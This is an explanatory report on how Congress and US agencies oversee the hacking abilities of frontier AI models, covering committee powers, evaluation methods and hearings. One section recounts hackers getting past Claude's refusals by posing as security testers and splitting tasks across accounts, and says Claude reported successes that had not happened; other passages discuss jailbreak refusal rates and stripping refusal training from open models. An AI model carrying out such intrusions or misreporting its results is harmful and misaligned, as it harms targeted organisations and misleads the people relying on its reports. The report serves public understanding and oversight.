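# How Congress and federal agencies oversee the hacking abilities of advanced AI models in the United States

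## The subcommittee, the agencies and what each may do

Congress and several federal agencies oversee the ability of advanced AI models to break into computer systems. The agencies test models and warn the owners of weak systems. Since an executive order of 2 June 2026, they can also study the strongest models before release if the developers agree. Committees of Congress question the agencies and the AI companies, and write the bills that could change what either may do. In the House of Representatives, the Committee on Homeland Security's small Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection does much of this work.

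### How a flaw becomes an attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By itself, a model only takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and given a task to work on over many steps. An agent looking for a way into a network can try one method, read the error message and try another.

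Suppose a small water utility's engineers log in from home through a remote-access program. The program reserves memory for a 64-character user name but never checks the length of the name it receives. A longer name overwrites the adjacent memory and, with the right characters, can make the program run the sender's commands. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. While the program's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is also called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An attacker who discovers it writes a short script that sends an overlong name with commands hidden inside. That script is an exploit, and it lets the attacker into the utility's network, perhaps as far as the pump controls. Later an outside researcher notices the flaw and tells the maker, who adds the missing check and releases a corrected version, called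 a patch. The utility stays exposed until an engineer installs the patch. Attackers hurry during that interval because they can locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one.

Frontier models speed up both the search for software flaws and the writing of exploits. In a June 2026 opening statement, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said that finding a serious unknown flaw in widely used software once took skilled researchers months, and that models can now find and exploit such flaws on their own (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He added that the most advanced models had gone to roughly fifty large companies instead of the public, so that the companies could repair their systems first. Ogles was arguing for action and offered no measurements. The same speed helps whichever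 side has the model, attackers or defenders, which is why the subject interests a committee concerned with power, water, hospitals and banks. Officials call these systems critical infrastructure because their failure would endanger the public.

### What a House subcommittee can do, and what it cannot

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), committees have only the powers that the House or Senate delegates to them, and their investigations must stay within their jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. The Homeland Security Committee delegates some of its powers to six subcommittees. The *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (Congressional Record, 2025) allow a subcommittee to meet, hold hearings, take testimony, mark up bills (review the text and vote on amendments) and report to the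 full committee. The 119th Congress sits from January 2025 to January 2027.

Holding hearings is the most visible of these powers. The subcommittee's chairman may set a date only with the approval of the full committee's chairman, who normally has to give the public a week's notice. Witnesses should submit written statements 48 hours before the hearing. Those from outside government must also disclose any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the subject. Two members are enough to take testimony. Each member has five minutes to question witnesses, with the two parties alternating, which leaves little time to follow up on a technical answer. Members may send further questions in writing for ten business days after the hearing. Hearings are open to the public unless members vote on the record, with a majority present, to close one on limited grounds such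 as danger to national security.

Any member may write to an agency or a company without such a procedure to ask for documents or an explanation, but the recipient may decline. A subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, is harder to ignore, but Ogles cannot issue one. The committee's rules give that power to the chairman of the full committee, who must first notify the senior member of the minority party. If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president can claim executive privilege over executive branch documents that reflect presidential deliberations, though a strong enough showing of need can overcome the claim.

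None of this lets the subcommittee tell an agency what to do. According to *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Sheffner, 2021), written for Congress by two attorneys, Congress generally needs a law to create an agency, give it powers, regulate it or fund it. Both houses must pass the law, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each house override a veto. Subpoenas are binding, but with most tools that don't require a law, Congress can only try to persuade agencies. A subcommittee that wants CISA to repair flaws faster can therefore ask it to, embarrass it or draft a bill.

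The full committee's chairman decides which bills the subcommittee receives and may take them back. A bill that the subcommittee approves still has to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate. The Committee on Appropriations handles funding separately. Officials still have reason to take a hearing seriously, because the members holding it also vote on their agency's budget and legal powers.

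Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, chairs the full committee, and Bennie Thompson of Mississippi is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Both also sit on the subcommittee ex officio, without a vote. Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, has been the subcommittee's ranking member since 28 April 2026. She accused Republicans of neglecting cybersecurity and decimating CISA's workforce in her office's *Ramirez Statement on Being Appointed Top Democrat* (2026). She replaced Eric Swalwell of California after he resigned from Congress, according to CyberScoop's *Rep. Delia Ramirez takes over as top House cybersecurity Dem*. The Clerk of the House's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee*, a membership list from Swalwell's time, shows five voting Republicans and four voting Democrats. Ramirez can question witnesses and write letters, and her side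 has a limited right to call its own witnesses. Unlike the chair, who comes from the party with the House majority, she cannot open an official investigation or convene an official hearing.

### What each agency is for

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It helps protect the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the mostly private owners of critical infrastructure. It also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using. Civilian federal agencies must follow CISA's Binding Operational Directives, but a water company can usually treat its guidance as advice. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the department 30 days to issue new directives and guidance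 through CISA, partly to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals intelligence agency in the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Its staff intercept foreign communications and help protect the government's military and intelligence networks, so they have experience of both attack and defence. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The director must first consult CISA's director and others.

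The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency better known for measurement and technical standards. CAISI is the only body here whose main work is evaluating AI, but the president's June order does not name it. The order gives Commerce a consulting role through NIST's director. By November 2026, CAISI was a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

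Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021. The director works in the Executive Office of the President, advises the president on cyber policy and tries to keep the agencies' work consistent. The director's influence comes from being consulted. The June order calls for the director's involvement in CISA's directives, a search for grant money, the design of the model tests and the NSA's decisions about individual models.

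The Treasury Department is the lead agency for financial-sector security, and the order put its secretary in charge of forming an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Companies and agencies are to use the clearinghouse to avoid scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. Treasury also shares responsibility with the NSA and CISA for designing the model tests and the voluntary framework under which developers may offer early access. The Commerce Department houses NIST and administers most controls on exports of commercial technology. Those controls can cover AI models as well as chips.

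### Which committee oversees which agency

Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* divides the House's work among committees. The rule mostly lists departments and subjects, so the committee responsible for a small office usually depends on which department the office is part of.

| Body or task | Where it sits | Main House committee |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
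| NSA | Department of Defense | Armed Services; Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science, Space, and Technology |
| National Cyber Director | Executive Office of the President | Oversight and Government Reform |
| Security of banks | Treasury, with the bank regulators | Financial Services |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign Affairs |

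Homeland Security's entry is narrower than the subcommittee's name suggests. The House added cybersecurity to it in January 2023, but only as a function of the Department of Homeland Security, which leaves out the cybersecurity work of the NSA and the Commerce Department. The subcommittee's leaders also describe their work as overseeing the department. Ogles told the June hearing that CISA's performance under the new order would be a "central oversight question" for them. MeriTalk's *Ramirez Named Top Democrat on House Cybersecurity Subcommittee* describes Ramirez's job as leading Democrats in overseeing CISA and other parts of the department.

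Agencies other than CISA do much of the testing. CISA helps design the classified tests, but the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models they single out, and CAISI's evaluators work for the Commerce Department. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the subcommittee can ask CISA what it did with the result, but the officials who ran the test answer mainly to other committees.

A separate clause of Rule X offers a way around this. It directs the Homeland Security Committee to review all government activities relating to homeland security, including how every other department deals with the Department of Homeland Security. Ogles could reasonably rely on it to ask the NSA what it tells CISA about a new model, and when. But the clause only lets the committee review and study, and a bill to change how the NSA tests models would still go first to the committees that oversee the NSA.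 The Intelligence Committee also has exclusive oversight of the sources and methods of the national intelligence programme, which includes much of the NSA's work, and the NSA could cite this to avoid answering. So the subcommittee seems to be limited less by a ban on asking than by how little it can offer or threaten if the NSA doesn't answer.

Export controls raise the same problem. In June 2026, Ramirez planned to ask officials how such controls would affect government agencies' own access to advanced models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Top House cyber lawmaker plans to introduce DHS overhaul bill*). The question matters to CISA, but the Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over export controls.

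Shared jurisdiction also slows bills. The House sent H.R. 5079, a cybersecurity bill from September 2025, to Homeland Security and five other committees, according to the legislative tracking service LegiPlex. The others were Oversight and Government Reform, Intelligence, Energy and Commerce, Armed Services, and Judiciary. Each committee was to consider the parts within its jurisdiction.

Hearings overlap in the same way. The Oversight Committee also has a cybersecurity subcommittee. The Senate panel that listed a 2026 hearing on attacks by AI agents is formally responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Several committees looking at one problem may catch more than a single committee would. But they may also ask similar witnesses similar questions while no one follows the process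 from a model's test at the NSA to a patch at a water utility.

### Timeline, November 2025 to December 2026

- November 2025: Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used AI in their operations. Thompson (2025), in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, cited the report the following month.
- 17 December 2025: The subcommittee held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) lists witnesses from Anthropic and Google.
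- April 2026: Garbarino and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, opened a joint investigation into the risks of Chinese AI models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.
- 28 April 2026: Ramirez became the subcommittee's ranking member.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed the order on AI innovation and security.
- 4 June 2026: The subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models, AI agents and AI coding tools.
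- 3 August 2026: The White House announced that the voluntary framework was final but did not publish it, as reported by Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- September 2026: The framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 2 December 2026: The House Oversight Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on AI-driven attacks, covered by White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.
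- 10 December 2026 (scheduled): The subcommittee is to hear four witnesses on frontier AI, encryption and readiness for a major incident, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*.

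## How fast AI hacking ability is growing, and how it is measured

Congressional committees have to rely on test results to learn how well AI models can hack, and many of the most detailed public results come from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. It sometimes tests models jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart.

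Evaluators give a model tools, a goal and a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model with a larger budget can try more things, so scores from tests with different budgets are hard to compare. The two institutes also test American models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what a model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards, which is more than it would do for an ordinary customer.

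### Exercises with a known answer

The simplest tests copy "capture the flag" competitions, in which hackers break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Evaluators give the model a small website, program or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness. Finding the hidden text proves the break-in, so a computer can mark the answer. The score is the share of exercises solved. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, the hardest meant for people with ten or more years' experience. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

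ExploitBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from Carnegie Mellon University, covers a narrower skill. The model receives one of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn it into an exploit. The score depends on how far the model gets, from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's commands. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the most capable models reached that last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. OpenAI later reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its next model scored 100%.

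These exercises are easy to repeat and compare. But the model is told where to look, and each exercise ends once it gets past one obstacle. A real intruder has to choose a target, get past several obstacles in a row and avoid detection.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated company network that an agent attacks over many steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a planned route of 32 steps. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Evaluators count how many steps the agent completes and in how many runs it reaches the end.

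Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Anthropic used the same name for both versions, so an agency that tests a model once, some weeks before release, may have results for a weaker version than the one customers receive.

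"The Last Ones" has an attack route planted by its builders, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, automated protection on its machines and no planted route. An agent starts with a network connection but no login, and must obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

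AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

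The range was also easier than its builders intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. A mistake in a router's settings let the agents pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. The testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. Nobody was watching the alerts. Still, the agents had to work out a route that no one had prepared, building or repairing their own tools, and AISI had not seen that in its earlier ranges.

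### Unknown flaws in real software

In the test closest to actual harm, the model searches real, current software for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real. NCSC NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that, by this measure, Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The summary, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, relies partly on Anthropic's own statements.

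A count like that is hard to turn into a score. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so the share found cannot be calculated, and a developer who spends more on the search will find more. People also have to confirm each report. Once the software's maker repairs a flaw, the next model cannot be given the same test.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, avoids part of the problem by setting fixed objectives on real software and hardware and sorting them by difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are probably only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge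 is for a model.

OpenAI uses such evidence to decide whether a model has crossed the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules. A model can qualify either by producing working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November 2026, and AISI said its own results supported that view for both Astra models. Zero Energy provides evidence mainly about the ability to plan and carry out an attack, and much less about the ability to produce zero-day exploits for many real systems.

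### Task length, and how fast it doubles

Scores from so many tests are hard to place on one scale, so AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete. Its staff first estimate how long a human expert would need for each capture-the-flag task. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. They then run the model on all the tasks and calculate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, measured by how long an expert would need, though the model itself may take more or less time.

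In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Software engineering data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its horizons are longer than AISI's, but the growth rates are roughly comparable.

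AISI's 4.7-month figure predates Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were released in the same month. Both models beat the trend by a wide margin, and AISI said it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. The test was also becoming too easy to measure the newest models well. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on a range, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

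AISI's estimate is still good enough for a rough calculation. If ability doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t days. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is about 143 days, and the subcommittee's hearings of 17 December 2025 and 4 June 2026 were 169 days apart, so ability grew by a factor of 2^(169/143), or about 2.3, between them. If the best model in December could reliably complete a one-hour task, the best model in June could reliably complete a task of about 2.3 hours. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and for a federal rule that takes two or three years to write.

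| Doubling time | Growth in 169 days | Growth in two years | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months (METR, software tasks) | 2.5 times | 53 times | 380 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.3 times | 34 times | 200 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 2.0 times | 19 times | 80 times |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.6 times | 8 times | 23 times |

At AISI's February rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow from one hour to 34 hours (most of a working week) in two years, and to 200 hours in three. The estimates differ little over the time between two hearings, but enormously over the time it takes to write a rule. AISI says its curve describes past results and is not a forecast, and no one has tested 200-hour tasks. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a rule that set a pass mark on one test would probably be out of date before it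 took effect.

### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionally more harm

A model that can complete a task twice as long will not do twice as much damage, because the damage also depends on how the defenders respond. In August 2026 CISA described simulated attacks in which its staff broke into two organisations, a water facility and a government body (Starks 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). The water facility's staff noticed quickly and cut the intruders off, while the government body failed to act on its security alerts. A time horizon does not measure that difference, and neither does a range in which nobody responds to an alarm. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

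Safeguards also limit how much of a model's ability an attacker can use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in company tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve requests still got through, and an attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

Short and simple attacks can also do a great deal of harm. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers, which schools and offices use around the world. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and they broke into the first victim in under four hours. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a venture capital firm's newsletter, reports that the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victim organisations in 48 countries, half of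 them schools. The attacker used a cheap model that anyone can download. The damage came from the attack's speed and the number of unpatched servers, and the attack required far less than the longest task a frontier model can complete.

Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, had told the subcommittee in June to expect this. Her written statement, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), describes criminals who combined a less advanced model with a "harness", software that gives the model tasks and carries out its commands. They had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen by then, but Joyce expected that other such exploits were already in use.

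### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified at the same hearing that the latest models' ability to find and exploit flaws was "clearly in line with empirical forecasts from over a year ago", according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

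*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), his written statement, describes the forecast he had in mind. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos reached 93%. The forecast was good, but SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering, and a model can improve at ordinary programming without improving equally at hacking. Meserole also pointed to the growing number of real software flaws found with AI. An AI agent found one in a common database program in 2024, Berkeley researchers used AI to find 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. These cases show that the ability was growing, but he cited no forecast of hacking ability based on them.

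Measurements of hacking itself support him only in part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, close enough to count as "on trend". Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, which is longer than the gap between the subcommittee's two hearings. AISI's time horizons are consistent with this. So Congress had good reason to expect better hacking models in 2026, but the trend gave it no reason to expect one as good as Mythos in April. A committee can use public data to plan for a steady trend, but it needs warning from the developer or whoever tested the model to learn of a jump early enough.

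Meserole's other claim, that many cyber benchmarks were nearing saturation, has held up well. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to 100% that their scores no longer show which is better. Mythos had already completed every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, and ExploitBench was saturated within months of the hearing. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, the model that scored 100% on ExploitBench scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The newer flaws may be more difficult. The model may also have learned about the older ones from public write-ups in its training data, in which case the 100% overstated its skill at unfamiliar problems.

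New tests also stop being useful quickly, since the Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI ran them on it. A perfect score in a developer's report gives a lower limit on what the model can do, but no upper limit. It is more useful for a member of Congress to ask which tasks the model failed and how recently they were written.

### Distillation and the lag of open-weight models

All the strongest models in these tests are closed-weight, which means their developers keep the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, on their own computers and sell access. These developers can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, change the model and run it in private. Its developer permanently loses those controls once the weights are released, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful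 requests.

One way developers can catch up with a stronger model is distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training their own model to answer in the same way. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model on an industrial scale, against its terms of service. The copy gains some of the original's abilities but none of the monitoring and filters that surround it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Test scores alone cannot show whether such an accusation is true, because a company might also catch up through its own research.

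Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and that the gap had fallen to roughly "four to six months". He thought distillation was partly responsible. AISI measures the gap between open and closed models, which overlaps with Meserole's because the leading open models are Chinese. Its evaluators match an open model to an older closed model with a similar score and count the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short exercises, but on the ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Meserole's figure for 2026 looks about right by this measure. The earlier gap he gave, 12 to 18 months, is longer than any AISI measured in 2025, but he did not date it.

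Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, about where Opus 4.6 had been five months earlier, and finished the range once in ten attempts. It did worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it did not get as far as running its own commands in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about half. The lag differs by skill, so a single figure in months does not describe it fully.

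Kimi K3 still clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had come out the month before. According to UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 on the range and scored 24% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32%. The hacking ability of the best open model can therefore rise noticeably within weeks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests.

The government could persuade or force one company to hold back a model, but that would only delay the spread of its hacking ability. A competitor may be the first to match it. Anthropic estimated in April that other companies would need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and beat it on some capture-the-flag tasks. Open models follow, and no American agency can recall them. They can also be much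 cheaper to use. AISI put the cost of a full run on one of its ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

At the June hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked what would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a software security company, replied that open models were only "a couple months behind" and that attackers could already use them. AISI's figures suggest that he understated the lag, perhaps by a lot for exploit writing. A delay of several months still helps if defenders with early access use it to repair their systems. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with the same abilities would appear between March and June 2027.

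## How the subcommittee learns what models can do: hearings, briefings and demonstrations

Most members of Congress need someone to explain what tests of a model's hacking abilities show. At a hearing in December 2025, Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, said that many members felt "really unqualified" to discuss AI and hacking. Members learn partly from public hearings, where witnesses testify under oath and the government prints a transcript, and partly from closed briefings, where companies or officials talk to members and staff and sometimes demonstrate a model. In both settings, most of the information since November 2025 has come from companies that build AI models or sell protection against hacking.

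### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, described the campaign to Congress at a hearing on 17 December. His sworn account is in the official hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*.

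The hackers built software around Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs. The software needed a person at only a few points. An operator entered a target, and Claude surveyed the target's systems and reported back. It worked on several targets at once. When the operator told it to continue, it searched for weak spots with ordinary security tools, many of which defenders also use. It then tried to exploit those weaknesses, move through the network and copy out valuable information. It sorted what it had taken by intelligence value and wrote a summary for the operator.

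The hackers tried this on about 30 organisations. In a letter to Anthropic summarising the company's report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) listed technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Graham said that only "a handful" of the attempts succeeded.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The hackers got around this by claiming to be doing ethical security testing. They also split each attack among many accounts, so that each request looked harmless by itself, and hid where they were connecting from. Anthropic noticed the attacks within two weeks of the first confirmed one. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

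Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tasks, and that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. Graham called the second figure a preliminary estimate. The first figure does not measure how important each task was, and people still decided when to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and what to take. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its work. It used no attack technique that was new to security experts.

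Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Some of its evidence was technical and came from the network the hackers used to hide. The targets also matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped work on Chinese national holidays. An impostor could fake a work schedule, so the technical evidence matters more, but Graham's statement did not include its details. No member questioned the attribution at the hearing.

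### The hearing of 17 December 2025

On 26 November, Garbarino, Ogles and Brecheen wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to testify. They sent similar requests to Google and to Quantum XChange, a company that sells protection against future code-breaking computers. The House Homeland Security Committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described an attack "against the U.S. company". That was a mistake. Graham made clear at the start of his testimony that the hackers had misused Anthropic's product to attack others and had not broken into Anthropic itself.

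Anthropic sent Graham instead of Amodei, and Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering. Quantum XChange did send its chief executive, Eddy Zervigon. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, a former security executive at Twitter who invests in cybersecurity start-ups.

Graham was a useful witness for the committee because he knew the technical evidence better than a chief executive probably would, but he could say little about the government's role. Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, and Graham offered to find out. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with that. A CISA official could probably have answered both questions. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, complained that departments passed him from one to another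 when he asked who was responsible for protecting communications. Thompson said in a written statement for the same hearing that he hoped CISA officials would appear before the committee soon.

The hearing lasted about two and a half hours. Thirteen members attended and eight asked questions, many of them about other subjects: immigration, the electricity data centres use, the sale of advanced chips to China and the future of encryption. The five-minute limit on each member's turn left little time to hear from four witnesses, and Brecheen ended his turn by giving Zervigon and Coates 20 seconds to share.

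Magaziner came closest to testing Anthropic's account. He asked why the company had needed about two weeks to notice the attack, and Graham described the false story, the divided tasks and the hidden connections. Magaziner replied that a request to find vulnerabilities ought to set off an alarm immediately. But defenders make the same request every day, so an alarm for each one would mostly catch honest customers. With little time left, Magaziner did not ask how Anthropic tells attackers from defenders, or how many similar campaigns it could have missed. He asked instead what regulation would ensure adequate safeguards. Hansen mentioned a security framework that Google had published, and Magaziner's time ended.

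Nobody asked which organisations the hackers had broken into, or whether any were American. Magaziner spoke of an attack on "U.S. organizations", and Coates wrote of targets across the United States. Graham's written statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies, which could include American firms. Members then used the incident to argue about American policy, especially the president's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

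On Anthropic's behalf, Graham asked Congress to restrict China's access to chips, put CAISI's testing programme into law and build better channels for sharing information about attacks. These proposals may all be sensible, but limits on chips would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the members weighing the proposals had learned about the attack from Anthropic itself.

Written questions after a hearing can make up for the short speaking turns, since a member has no time limit and the witness can consult colleagues. The record of this hearing contains seven, all from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who had attended but not spoken. They were about quantum computing, cloud services and encryption, and the answers added nothing about the attack. Graham repeated his three recommendations in his answer, this time asking Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. The record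 does not include the answer he had promised Brecheen.

LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that the members discussed no concrete legislative proposals. Ogles suggested a bipartisan working group of outside experts that would report to the subcommittee, and promised to contact each witness personally.

### Closed briefings and demonstrations

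In the spring of 2026, the committee learned about AI models mostly in private. Garbarino was holding a series of closed meetings with technology executives, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with the committee in March.

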